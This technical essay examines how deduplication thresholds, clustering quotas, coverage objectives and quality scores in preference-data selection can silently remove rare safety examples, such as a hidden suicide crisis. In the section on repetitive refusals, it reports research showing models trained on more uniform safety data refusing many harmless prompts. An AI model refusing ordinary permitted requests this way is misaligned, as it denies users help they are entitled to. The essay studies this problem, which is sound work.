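In the test with 939 dangerous prompts, the average normalized similarity between a prompt and its closest safe version was 0.682 under both SBERT-all and ST5-Base. For SBERT-all, this converts to a cosine similarity of 0.092 + 0.682 × 0.908, or about 0.71. For ST5-Base, it converts to 0.721 + 0.682 × 0.279, or about 0.91. The same calculation gives the last column of the table below.

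| Embedding model | Random average | Normalized similarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.127 | 0.636 | 0.68 |
| SBERT-all | 0.092 | 0.682 | 0.71 |
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.379 | 0.571 | 0.73 |
| Sup-SimCSE | 0.185 | 0.732 | 0.78 |
| ST5-XXL | 0.656 | 0.596 | 0.86 |
| ST5-Base | 0.721 | 0.682 | 0.91 |

A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would merge a random pair of average similarity under ST5-Base but not under any of the other ten models. A developer who switched from ST5-Base to SBERT-all would have to lower the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.67 to keep the filter equally strict. Developers can easily measure the average similarity of random pairs, so they have no good reason to copy a threshold from a project that used a different embedding model.

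This is less of a concern when the embedding model spreads texts well and the threshold is high, because the filter then keeps most such pairs. At the 0.92 threshold in CuratorKIT's documentation, it would keep the average pair under all 11 models, but at the 0.70 threshold in *RMGAP*, it would do so only under text-embedding-3-large.

An average pair is probably not the hardest case, however, because GPT-4's safe versions often changed more than one word. For example, one safe version of "How can I cause the most pain to a human?" was a question about how to help someone in pain feel better. All the prompts were also short and in English. As with MinHash, longer messages that differ in only one word are likely to score higher.

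### Reversed instructions in newer tests

More recent tests show that two instructions can differ by one word, have opposite meanings, and still score above a high similarity threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested nine setups of seven embedding models on pairs of short instructions, mostly about software and medicine. One instruction was for staff to withhold a study drug from any participant who reported chest tightness. Changing "withhold" to "administer" gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 under the one setup in use in a real product. A filter with a threshold of 0.95 would delete one of the two instructions.

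LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, includes a filter that removes texts too similar to ones it keeps, with a default similarity threshold of 0.95. In Frias's tests, it dropped a text that contradicted the one it kept between 20% and 90% of the time. This happens because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it in new words. The Jaccard similarity (J), which MinHash estimates, was about 0.72 between the original instructions and their reversals, but only about 0.06 between the originals and faithful restatements. So a filter could easily keep two versions of the same advice and delete the one that contradicts them, a bias that choosing a random subset would avoid.

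Frias also tested a product's existing check for rewrites that change an instruction's meaning. It missed all 56 harmful changes. It was worst at telling faithful rewrites from those that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity, and somewhat better with negation. Preference pairs about medication doses could easily differ in these ways.

When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two strongest models rated the paraphrase as more similar in 79 to 90% of comparisons, so choosing a better embedding model helps. But the best threshold depended on how much wording the two texts shared, so no single threshold worked well. The tests were small, with ten pairs per condition and one annotator, and they involved no preference data. *Sentence Smith* (2025), a broader test of embedding models, reports that edits that reversed a statement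 caused errors in 29% of cases, so the problem seems to be common but far from universal.

### Which part of a preference pair to compare

In preference data, the effect of a threshold also depends on which text goes into the embedding. If the filter compares only prompts, it keeps just one of the pairs that start from the same crisis, even though a model could learn something different from each. In one pair about the microchip, the worse answer might ignore the signs of distress. In another, it might give the crisis line number but refuse to help with the registration, and in a third it might lecture the user.

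In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) tried to use only the embedding of a prompt to predict whether an answer to it was safe. This worked fairly well on PKU-SafeRLHF as a whole, because some prompts attract more unsafe answers than others. On pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, it performed exactly at chance, because both answers have the same prompt embedding.

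Comparing embeddings can miss the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt, because the two are usually about the same thing. In PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, Kadadekar found that the average embeddings of safe and unsafe answers had a cosine similarity of 0.947 to 0.999, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. Individual answers will differ more than this, because averaging removes most of what is particular to each one. But the embeddings did contain information about safety. Under one model, scoring answers by their similarity to the average safe answer picked the safe one in only 48% of pairs, while scoring them along the line from the average unsafe answer to the average safe one picked it in 73%. Ordinary cosine similarity gives that line no special weight, so differences in topic can easily outweigh differences in safety.

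Embedding the whole dialogue preserves the earlier context, but the dialogue may be too long for the embedding model. Two widely used models in Kadadekar's study accept at most 256 and 384 tokens, and such models normally cut off the end of a longer text. If a user reveals a suicide plan in the last message of a long conversation, that message may not affect the embedding. Adding both answers makes the text longer, and if the worse answer comes last, it is cut first. A developer can avoid this by embedding each part separately or by using a model that accepts longer texts.

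Another option is to embed each conversation together with a description written by a language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used this method to search for pairs similar to those its reward model had ranked wrongly. The description covered the type of task, how controversial it was, what a good answer should do and how an annotator should judge it. The method was used to find more data rather than delete any, but a filter could use it too. If the language model wrote that a good answer in the microchip conversation should ask about suicide, the embedding would probably move away from those of ordinary questions about pets.

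A developer can also subtract the embedding of the worse answer from that of the better one and compare the results:

d = embedding of the better answer − embedding of the worse answer

If two annotators disagree about the same two answers, their pairs have opposite difference vectors, with a cosine similarity of −1, so the filter keeps both. But pairs about unrelated hazards can have similar difference vectors if the better answer always refuses and the worse one always complies. Some evidence suggests that safety pairs share a direction. Kadadekar averaged the differences between safe and unsafe answers over many prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF and used the result to score answers to new prompts. A random safe answer scored higher than a random unsafe one 67 to 74% of the time, which would be unlikely if the differences had nothing in common. DOG-DPO, a method for selecting preference pairs, also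 uses difference vectors.

A cautious filter would delete a pair only if both its prompt and its answers closely match those of another pair. This keeps more redundant pairs, but it protects varied answers to one crisis as well as similar answers to different ones. Developers also need to check what the filter compares new data with. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how CuratorKIT can store the embeddings of everything it accepted in earlier runs and reject new examples that are too similar. If a developer collects more crisis pairs because the model handles crises badly, the filter may reject many of them as repeats.

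### Refusals that sound alike

Suppose one user asks for help making a nerve agent and another asks for software to track an ex-partner's phone. If the better answer to both is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", a filter that compares only the better answers will delete one of the pairs, including its prompt.

Refusals in some datasets are repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided the number of different two-word sequences in a dataset's answers by the total number of two-word sequences. The ratios were 0.048, 0.103 and 0.152 for three safety datasets, compared with 0.205 for general data. These answers were for supervised fine-tuning. Standard refusals are much less common in public preference data. In the three datasets that Kadadekar tested, which included PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, at most 5.1%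 of safe answers and 2.0% of unsafe ones began with a standard refusal.

Refusals also don't always have similar embeddings. BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, report that 100 refusals had an average cosine similarity of 0.377 with one another, while the harmful requests that prompted them averaged 0.519. In that case, comparing answers would merge fewer pairs than comparing prompts. The refusals may be less similar because a refusal often mentions the specific request and includes an alternative.

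The researchers' own embedding method can place different harmful requests close together, because it represents a request by the answer a language model would probably give, and those answers may be similar refusals. When the researchers looked up texts close to a request for code that steals data from a website, one of the two examples they printed was a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. An embedding like this would be a poor choice for a filter meant to distinguish between hazards.

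Removing some uniform refusals could still improve a model. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on mixtures with different amounts of safety data, its refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 63% to 84% as the safety share rose from 0 to 40%. The repetition may be part of the cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned models on safety answers that gave only the reasons for not helping. Adding "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every answer made the models refuse more harmless requests, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing.

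Both experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so the effect may be weaker in preference training, where the model also has a worse answer for comparison. But they suggest that keeping both prompts and rewriting one refusal to address the particular danger is better than deleting the pair. This removes the repetition while keeping the hazard in the training data.

### Translations as near-duplicates

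A multilingual embedding model places texts in different languages in one space, so a prompt and its translation can count as near-duplicates even if they have no words in common. MinHash would normally keep both. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a study of users on a chat platform, used such a model to group messages in several languages by topic. Messages within a topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.881. Sharing a topic can therefore be enough to produce a score above some of the thresholds developers use. The average covers all the messages in a topic, whatever their language, so it doesn't measure how close translations are.

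It is hard to find direct evidence on whether such filters remove safety examples in smaller languages. *Multilingual De-Duplication Strategies* (Pasch, 2024) compared two ways of finding duplicates across languages in business data. Translating the text into English and then using an English embedding model worked significantly better than using a multilingual model. A filter that uses multilingual embeddings may therefore miss some translations and keep safety examples by accident. A developer who translates first would probably lose more of them.

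The loss could be large, because translating English prompts is an obvious way to get safety data in a language that has little of its own. Suppose a developer translates 100 English safety prompts into nine other languages, and a filter treats every translation as a duplicate. It keeps one version of each prompt, or 100 of the 1,000. If it chooses at random, each language has about 10 left. If it keeps the version with the highest quality score, and that score favors English, the other nine languages may have none. Ordinary conversations written in those languages would stay because they aren't translations, so the share of safety data would fall most in the languages where it was probably already lowest.

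Removing translations would matter less if a model applied what it learned about a hazard in English to every other language. A developer who doesn't want to rely on that can filter each language separately, which keeps the translations and still removes repeats within each language.

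## Cluster quotas and coverage selection

After removing near-duplicates, a developer may still have more preference pairs than the training budget allows. Four rules are common for choosing a varied subset. The developer can take the same number of examples from each cluster, repeatedly add the example farthest from those already chosen, choose a subset that represents the whole pool well, or choose examples whose embeddings point in as many different directions as possible. The choice matters a lot for rare cases, because the same 100 pairs may all be kept under one rule and almost all be dropped under another.

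*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) points out that existing diversity-based methods were designed for fine-tuning data rather than preference pairs, although DOG-DPO is an exception.

### Equal quotas

For example, a developer might need to cut the pool of 100,000 preference pairs, 100 of which concern one rare hazard, to 10,000. The developer sorts the pool into 100 clusters with k-means and draws 100 pairs at random from each. If the rare pairs form their own cluster, the filter keeps all 100, and their share rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. If they fall in a cluster of 5,000 pairs about medication, the filter keeps only 2% of that cluster, which leaves about 2 rare pairs on average and a 13% chance of none. A random sample of 10,000 from the whole pool would contain about 10 rare pairs.

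With N pairs in the pool, K clusters and m pairs in the cluster that holds the rare cases, the comparison with a random subset simplifies to:

retention rate under equal quotas / retention rate in a random subset = (N / K) / m

N / K is the average cluster size, here 1,000. Rare cases are therefore kept at a higher rate than in a random subset if their cluster is smaller than average, and at a lower rate if it is larger. The formula doesn't apply when a cluster is smaller than its quota, because the filter then keeps the whole cluster. The number of clusters affects both the quota and whether the rare pairs are clustered separately from their neighbors.

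| Clusters | Quota per cluster | Where the 100 rare pairs are | Rare pairs kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | Inside a cluster of 20,000 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | Inside a cluster of 5,000 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | In a cluster of their own | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | In five clusters of 20 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | In a cluster of their own | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | In ten clusters of 10 | 10 |

The best number of clusters for this hazard is one at which the rare pairs have just separated from everything else. With too few clusters, the rare pairs are grouped with many others, and with too many, the quota is so small that even a pure cluster of rare pairs keeps no more of them than a random subset would. A developer can't find the best number without labels, and it will be different for the next hazard.

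Rare cases that resemble ordinary requests may never form their own clusters. Suppose the 100 rare pairs are spread over all the clusters in proportion to their sizes, with a poem expressing suicidal thoughts among the other poems and the microchip conversation among the questions about pets. The gains in small clusters then cancel out the losses in large ones, and on average 10 of the rare pairs are kept, as in a random subset.

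*OnceSelect* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning data with images and text, sets each cluster's quota in proportion to its size rather than giving every cluster the same quota. In the example, that would keep 10 of the 100 rare pairs if they had their own cluster. This removes the risk that random sampling would keep fewer by chance, but it doesn't raise the rare pairs' share of the data.

Developers sometimes check a subset by counting how many clusters it reaches. *SPICE* (2026) describes sorting a fine-tuning pool of more than 90,000 examples into 1,000 clusters and selecting about 10% of the examples. Every method it compared reached more than 80% of the clusters, which the paper treats as evidence of broad coverage. But a subset that reaches 80% of the clusters leaves 200 unrepresented, and if those are mostly small, a rare hazard is most likely to be in one of them.

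### Why k-means merges small groups

K-means is not very good at giving small groups their own clusters. It tries to minimize the total squared distance between examples and their cluster centers, and a large group contributes far more to that total than a small one. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* with points on a line: 5,000 spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two at 2 and two at 3. A person asked to make three clusters would put the centers at 1, 2 and 3. K-means splits the 5,000 points in half and merges the two small groups around a center at 2.5, because this reduces the total by about two-thirds. If a developer then picked two points at random from each cluster, there would be a one-in-three chance that both points from the merged cluster came from the same small group, leaving out the other group.

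The same thing happens with real data. When Vo and colleagues sorted web images into 10,000 clusters, 300 of them contained images of websites. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) reports that k-means places most centers near common image classes and only a few near rare ones.

A result from the 1960s to 1980s, which Vo and colleagues apply to this problem, shows how strong the effect is. If p is the density of the data at some point and the embeddings have d dimensions, then with many clusters the density of the centers is proportional to:

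p^(d / (d + 2))

Equal quotas pick examples at roughly this density, while random selection picks them at density p. Compared with random selection, equal quotas therefore favor an example in a region 1,000 times sparser than another by a factor of 1,000^(2 / (d + 2)). This factor is 100 in one dimension, 3.2 in ten, and only 1.02 in 768, a common size for text embeddings. Texts probably vary along far fewer than 768 independent directions, so the true advantage should be larger than 2%. But with many clusters, equal quotas may be much closer to random selection than they look.

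Vo and colleagues solve this by running k-means again on the centers, then on the centers of those centers, and so on. Each round spreads the centers more evenly between dense and sparse regions. The developer then takes up to n examples from each top-level cluster, or all of them if the cluster has fewer than n, and adjusts n until the subset has the right size. The method applies the same rule within each cluster at the levels below.

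They tested this by selecting 100 million images from a pool of 743 million web images to train an image model. iNaturalist 2018 tests species recognition, and many of its species have few photos. A model trained on the whole pool reached 65.9% accuracy on this test. Models trained on the selected images reached 70.1% with one level of clustering, 73.8% with two, 76.2% with three and 75.7% with four. This is good evidence that balancing can help with rare categories, although the baseline was the whole pool, not a random subset of the same size.

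The gains depended on the embeddings. When the researchers clustered the images using embeddings from a model trained on the unbalanced pool, accuracy fell to 63.0%, worse than with no selection. Balancing also shrank large clusters of bedrooms, other interiors and buildings from 5% of the pool to 0.6% of the subset, and the model became slightly worse at tasks such as estimating depth in a scene. The method also improved language models trained on web text, but the tests covered general knowledge and reasoning, and nobody has shown that it would separate a hazard from the harmless texts around it.

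Clustering at several levels can't fully balance a dataset when some clusters have too few examples. Chen (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, applied the method to images of tissue and found that the smallest top-level clusters ran out of examples during sampling. Every subset with more than 1% of the data stayed unbalanced. For rare cases this is a fairly good outcome, because the filter has kept every available example, and any remaining shortage is a reason to collect more.

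### Farthest-first selection

The other three rules don't need clusters. Farthest-first selection starts with one example and repeatedly adds the one that is farthest from everything already chosen. It is a quick, approximate way to solve the k-center problem, which is to choose a subset S of a fixed size that minimizes:

max over all examples i of (min over chosen examples j of distance(i, j))

The rule aims to leave no example in the pool very far from its nearest chosen example. It ignores frequency, so a single odd text and a group of 10,000 texts have the same influence if they are equally far from the chosen examples.

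The number of rare pairs that survive therefore depends on how different they are from the rest of the pool and from one another. If annotators wrote 100 crisis prompts from one template, the rule may choose one early and leave the other 99 until almost everything else is at least as well covered. If the 100 are all unusual and unlike each other, most of them could survive. But farthest-first selection is bad at keeping dangerous texts that look ordinary. The message about the button battery lies very close to the one about the coin, so once the subset includes the coin message, the battery message is among the last the rule would add.

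### Facility location

Facility location takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses so that customers are close to one. It chooses the subset S that maximizes:

F(S) = sum over all examples i of (max over chosen examples j of similarity(i, j))

The facility location objective adds up each pool example's similarity to its nearest chosen example, so a small improvement for thousands of common examples can outweigh a large improvement for a few rare ones. The k-center objective depends only on the worst-covered example. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) tries both objectives for choosing fine-tuning data.

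Finding the best subset would take far too long, so a program repeatedly adds whichever example increases F(S) most. According to the software library *Submodlib* (2022), this method guarantees at least about 63% of the best possible value and often gets above 90%. But the guarantee applies to the total value, so a subset could reach 99% of the best total without including any rare cases.

Facility location can favor large groups, because a second or even a hundredth pick from a group of 5,000 can still bring many of its members closer to a chosen example. *MILO* (2023), a method for choosing training data, instead describes one representative per cluster as enough to maximize the objective, which would prevent extra picks from dense regions. That is right if every cluster is so tight that one example represents all the others almost perfectly, but real groups are looser.

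Facility location should share the tendency of k-means to put most of its centers in dense regions, because their objectives are nearly the same. For embeddings of length 1, squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so maximizing F(S) with cosine similarity is the same as minimizing the total squared distance from each example to its nearest chosen example. This is the k-means objective, except that each center has to be a real example.

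Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion from experiments. They built 53 fine-tuning datasets of 10,000 examples using different selection rules and measured each dataset's diversity in several ways. They inferred from the scores that k-means quotas and facility location probably take more examples from dense regions, while farthest-first selection and filters that require a minimum distance do the opposite. They didn't count rare cases directly.

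### Determinants

Determinant-based selection compares only the chosen examples with one another. It puts their similarities in a square matrix K, with 1s on the diagonal, and maximizes log det(K). For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 1 when s is 0, 0.0975 when s is 0.95, and 0 when the examples are identical. With more examples, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape their vectors span, so it is close to 0 when one example's vector is nearly a combination of the others.

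Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, point out that if the table contains cosine similarities between 768-dimensional embeddings, its determinant is zero for any subset of more than 768 examples, because the embeddings have only 768 independent directions. They instead use a similarity that falls off exponentially with squared distance, which lets them choose 10,000 examples.

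Like farthest-first selection, the rule ignores how many examples a group has. The table below shows how the three rules score three candidates for the next pick. The first is another pair about polite emails, from a group of 5,000. Choosing it would raise the average similarity between the group's pairs and their nearest chosen examples from 0.80 to 0.82. The second comes from a group of 100 crisis pairs and would raise their average from 0.4 to 0.8. The third is garbled text that resembles nothing else. For simplicity, distance is 1 minus similarity, and the determinant compares each candidate only with its nearest chosen example.

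| Candidate | Similarity to nearest chosen example | Distance (farthest-first) | Gain in F(S) (facility location) | 1 − s² (determinant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite email | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 | 0.36 |
| Crisis pair | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100 × 0.4 = 40 | 0.84 |
| Garbled text | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.99 |

None of the three rules would choose the crisis pair first. Facility location would start with the email and choose the crisis pair once another email added less than 40 to the total. The other two would start with the garbled text and choose the crisis pair once no junk was left.

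### Junk and rare cases

Garbled text is a serious problem for rules that favor unusual examples. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 pairs are junk, such as broken characters or answers to the wrong prompt, and each is unlike everything else. Farthest-first selection would probably keep nearly all of them. They make up 0.2% of the pool, but would make up about 2% of a subset of 10,000 and 20% of a subset of 1,000. *Greedy Strategy Works for k-Center Clustering with Outliers and Coreset Construction* (2019) states that the farthest example is "very likely to be an outlier", and proposes drawing a small random sample from the farthest examples instead of always taking the farthest one.

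Vo and colleagues saw a similar effect within clusters. When they selected the images farthest from each cluster's center instead of random ones, accuracy on iNaturalist 2018 fell from 75.7% to 68.4%. They attribute the drop to the selected images lying near the boundaries between clusters, where they don't spread evenly over the data.

Deleting outliers first can delete the rare cases too. Some clustering methods, such as DBSCAN, label an example as noise if too few others lie within a set distance. A developer might also drop all clusters below a minimum size. If the 100 rare pairs formed 20 clusters of 5, a minimum size of 10 would remove all of them while shrinking the pool by only 0.1%. Published counts of how many safety examples such cleaning removes are hard to find.

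Cleaning may also explain why farthest-first selection sometimes does well. Yang and colleagues found that it gave the best average results of the methods they compared when the base model was Qwen-2.5-7B, while k-means quotas did best for LLaMA-3-8B. They had already filtered anomalous examples out of the pool, so their result shows that the rule can work well on clean data, but not whether the cleaning removed any rare cases.

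The closest test of how well selection rules distinguish rare groups from junk is in *Complement Submodular Information Measures for Balanced and Robust Data Selection* (Iyer, 2026). Iyer created artificial data with large, medium and small groups, added isolated outliers, and measured what each rule selected. With facility location, the small groups' share of the subset was 0.95 times their share of the pool, slightly less than a random subset would average. Determinant-based selection nearly doubled their share, to 1.89 times, but 36% of the examples it chose were outliers, compared with 24% for facility location.

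Iyer then changed the objectives to count what the filter leaves behind as well as what it selects. In the new version of facility location, an example contributes the smaller of two numbers, its similarity to the nearest chosen example and its similarity to the nearest example left out:

sum over all examples i of min(max over chosen j of similarity(i, j), max over unchosen j of similarity(i, j))

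An isolated outlier contributes little whether or not the filter chooses it, because no similar example received the opposite decision. A small group can contribute a lot if the filter chooses only some of its members. The same change to the determinant rule raised the ratio for small groups from 1.89 to 3.79 and cut the proportion of outliers from 36% to 14%.

These are large improvements, and the idea seems promising for hazards with several similar examples. It wouldn't help with a hazard that has only one example, because no method that uses only distances can distinguish that example from junk. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that coverage objectives of this kind don't preserve rare behavior unless a developer builds it into the data or the objective. One way to do this for safety data is to set quotas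 by hazard category.

### QDIT and the worst tenth of answers

The main early evidence that coverage selection helps a model's weakest answers comes from Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*. Their method, Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning (QDIT), combines facility location with a quality score for each example. At every step, it adds the example with the highest value of:

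(1 − α) × gain in F(S) + α × quality

The method selects on quality alone when α is 1 and is ordinary facility location when α is 0. The researchers set α to 0.7 for four of their five datasets and 0.9 for the fifth. They computed similarity from the instructions only.

The datasets, all for supervised fine-tuning, were Alpaca (52,000 examples), Dolly (15,000), UltraChat (1.3 million), LMSYS-Chat (1 million) and a mixture of 270,000. The researchers chose 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. A reward model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to general test prompts. The table shows the average score for the lowest-scoring 10% of answers, which the researchers call worst-case performance.

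| Dataset | Random | Quality only | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 2.62 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 2.58 | 3.39 | 3.55 |
| Mixture | 2.26 | 2.97 | 3.05 |
| Alpaca | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.51 |
| Dolly | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.23 |

QDIT did better than quality-only selection on all five datasets, by 5.2% on average, while the mean score over all answers rose by only 1.5%. So diversity helped most where the model was weakest. But on every dataset except Alpaca, quality-only selection achieved 80 to 90% of QDIT's improvement over random selection. The test may also favor quality selection, because reward models produced both the test scores and, for every dataset except Alpaca, the quality scores used for selection.

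Results were less consistent on a second measure, in which Claude 2 compared the models' answers to the hardest tenth of prompts with answers from a model trained on all of Alpaca. QDIT scored higher than quality-only selection on four datasets but lower on the mixture. On Alpaca, it scored 0.924, slightly below random selection at 0.931.

More importantly, the worst tenth of answers consists of whichever answers a model did badly on, so it can contain different prompts for different models, and most of them may be harmless requests rather than rare hazards. In a test with 1,000 prompts, it would contain 100 answers. If one of these was to a suicidal user and its score fell by 5 points, the worst-case average would fall by 0.05, which is less than QDIT's gain of 0.09 on UltraChat. A reward model might not even give the failed answer a lower score, since a clear list of steps for changing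 a microchip registration looks like a good answer. The result is a reason to expect fewer poor answers in general, but it is very weak evidence about how a model responds in a crisis.

Bukharin and colleagues also tried two simpler ways to add diversity. One took an equal number of the best examples from each cluster. The other combined a quality ranking with a similarity threshold, much like Meta's rule for Llama 3. On UltraChat, both were slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the lowest-scoring tenth. The researchers suggest that equal quotas force the filter to take poor examples from poor clusters, and that clustering is difficult when a dataset is large and unbalanced. Too much diversity also harmed QDIT, whose results dropped sharply with α at 0.1.

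### Later tests

QDIT's average gains have held up, but they are small. *MIG* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested QDIT by using it to select 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied fine-tuning dataset of 939,000. The paper also tested CaR, which takes high-quality examples from each cluster. The scores average nine benchmarks, with half the weight on knowledge tests and half on conversation tests.

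| Base model | Random | CaR | QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 |

These averages include some large losses on individual tests. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, QDIT scored 4 to 7 points below random selection for all three models. With Mistral, CaR scored 9% on a programming test, compared with 42% for random selection, although its overall average was only 2 points lower. It isn't clear why, and some other selection methods had the same problem with Mistral. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the worst-tenth test, so the evidence for QDIT on that measure still comes mainly from the original experiments.

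*Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) tested quotas without any quality score. It divided the data into as many clusters as there were examples to select, then took one example at random from each. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, this did about as well as random selection, as the density formula would predict. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, it usually did better than random selection. Training on 5% of the data chosen this way gave 62.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.2% for random selection and 62.2% for training on everything. On a programming test, the method did worse than random selection at 5% of the data (31.8% against 36.5%) but better at 25% (40.2% against 37.5%).

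Pandia and colleagues conclude that coverage matters more than difficulty when choosing fine-tuning data, but they measure coverage by how closely the mix of clusters in the subset matches the mix in the full data. By this measure, raising a hazard's share from 0.1% to 1% makes coverage worse. Random selection scored best among the methods they first compared because it changes the mix least. A developer who reads that a method has good coverage should check whether it keeps some of every kind of example or only preserves the original proportions, which may leave just 10 of the 100 rare pairs.

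In the one relevant measurement on preference data, Wang and colleagues used determinants to compare the diversity of nine fine-tuning datasets and four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They represented each preference pair by how it would change a model's relative preference for the better answer, so both answers counted. The preference datasets were generally more diverse than the fine-tuning datasets. In fine-tuning experiments on Alpaca, which is repetitive, determinant-based selection raised the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers from 18% to 26%. On the more diverse UltraChat, the rate was 58% with the same method and 57% with a random subset. If preference data behave in the same way, selecting for diversity may bring little average benefit over a random subset, and a developer would need a separate reason to use it, such as keeping examples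 of particular hazards.

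## Quality and difficulty scores that decide which examples survive

Most diversity filters also use a score to choose which of several similar pairs to keep. Meta's rule for Llama 3 used quality multiplied by difficulty, and QDIT weighs quality against coverage. A score can turn a random loss of rare cases into a systematic one. Suppose 100 groups of near-duplicates each contain four ordinary pairs and one in which the user is in danger. Keeping one pair per group at random would preserve about 20 of the pairs involving danger, while a score that always ranked those pairs below their neighbors would remove all 100.

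### Four scores for a preference pair

The simplest score is a quality rating from a judge, usually a language model. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, asked GPT-4 to rate how useful prompts were for training, and told it that a useful prompt is concise and specific and clearly asks a question. A person in crisis may write a long, confused message with no question in it, which would get a poor rating.

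A developer can also filter by the reward gap, the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one. The scores may come from a separate reward model or from a model trained with DPO. If the gap is negative, the scoring model gave a higher score to the answer that the annotators marked as worse. Other filters use the quality of the worse answer alone, or how difficult the pair is for the model to learn.

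The same crisis can fare very differently under these scores. The table shows three invented pairs, with marks out of 10 from a judge that detects the danger.

| The two answers | Better | Worse | Keep large gaps | Keep small gaps | Require a good worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One asks about suicide, the other ignores the signs | 9 | 1 | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Both ask about suicide, one more tactfully | 9 | 8 | Drop | Keep | Keep |
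| Both ignore the signs, one is better written | 3 | 2 | Drop | Keep | Drop |

The pair with the clearest lesson survives only if the developer keeps pairs with large score gaps and the judge's scores reflect the danger. If they don't, the judge might give 9 to the steps for changing the microchip registration and 4 to the answer that includes a question about suicide. The correct label then looks like a mistake because the preferred answer scored 5 points below the rejected one, a gap of −5.

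### RIP and the prompts it removes

Yu and colleagues developed a filter called Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which assumes that poor prompts lead to poor and uneven answers. They took 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had Llama 3.1 8B write 64 answers to each. A reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a preference pair. The best version of RIP kept a prompt only if it passed three tests:

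- The worse answer was longer than the median worse answer.
- The worse answer scored above the median worse answer.
- The reward gap was below the median gap.

RIP kept only 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts. A model trained on them with DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 57.8% on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, compared with 48.4% when trained on all 20,000. For Llama 3.3 70B, filtering raised the win rate from 54.3% to 67.7%. A version of RIP also worked on HelpSteer2, where people had scored the answers, so the gains don't depend on one model or one source of scores.

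RIP also removed every prompt that the researchers classed as unsafe. They had GPT-4 answer each prompt three times, and counted the prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined at least once for safety reasons. Of the original prompts, 12.27% were unsafe, so a random subset of 4,538 would have contained about 557 unsafe prompts.

The length rule alone reduced the unsafe share to 0.02%, and the rule on the worse answer's reward reduced it to 0.04%. Yu and colleagues explain that the worse answers to unsafe prompts are typically short and low-scoring. A one-line refusal, for example, is far shorter than the median answer.

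This is strong evidence that a quality filter can remove a whole category of safety-relevant prompts while improving general results. It is weaker evidence about rare hazards, because 12% is not rare and the count combines everything GPT-4 declines, from weapons to sexual fiction. It also doesn't show how the trained model behaves on safety, since Yu and colleagues ran no safety evaluation. They suggest that safety might improve in the best case and recommend evaluating it.

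Disguised cases may be more likely to survive RIP. If all 64 answers to the microchip conversation overlook the signs of distress, the worst could still be long and well written, so the rare prompt would stay in the data. But the resulting pair would train the model to prefer the clearest instructions for changing the registration, even though that answer also overlooks the distress.

### Pairs that are too hard for the model

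Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too hard for a model to learn from, even if their labels are correct. Their method, Selective DPO, splits the data at random into two halves, trains a model on each half, and uses each model to score the half it hasn't seen. It does this three times and averages each pair's loss:

loss = −log P(better answer preferred)

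The loss is 0.13 if the scoring model gives the better answer an 88% chance of being preferred, 0.69 at 50% and 1.31 at 27%. Selective DPO then trains the final model only on the pairs with the lowest losses, the easiest half in the case of UltraFeedback.

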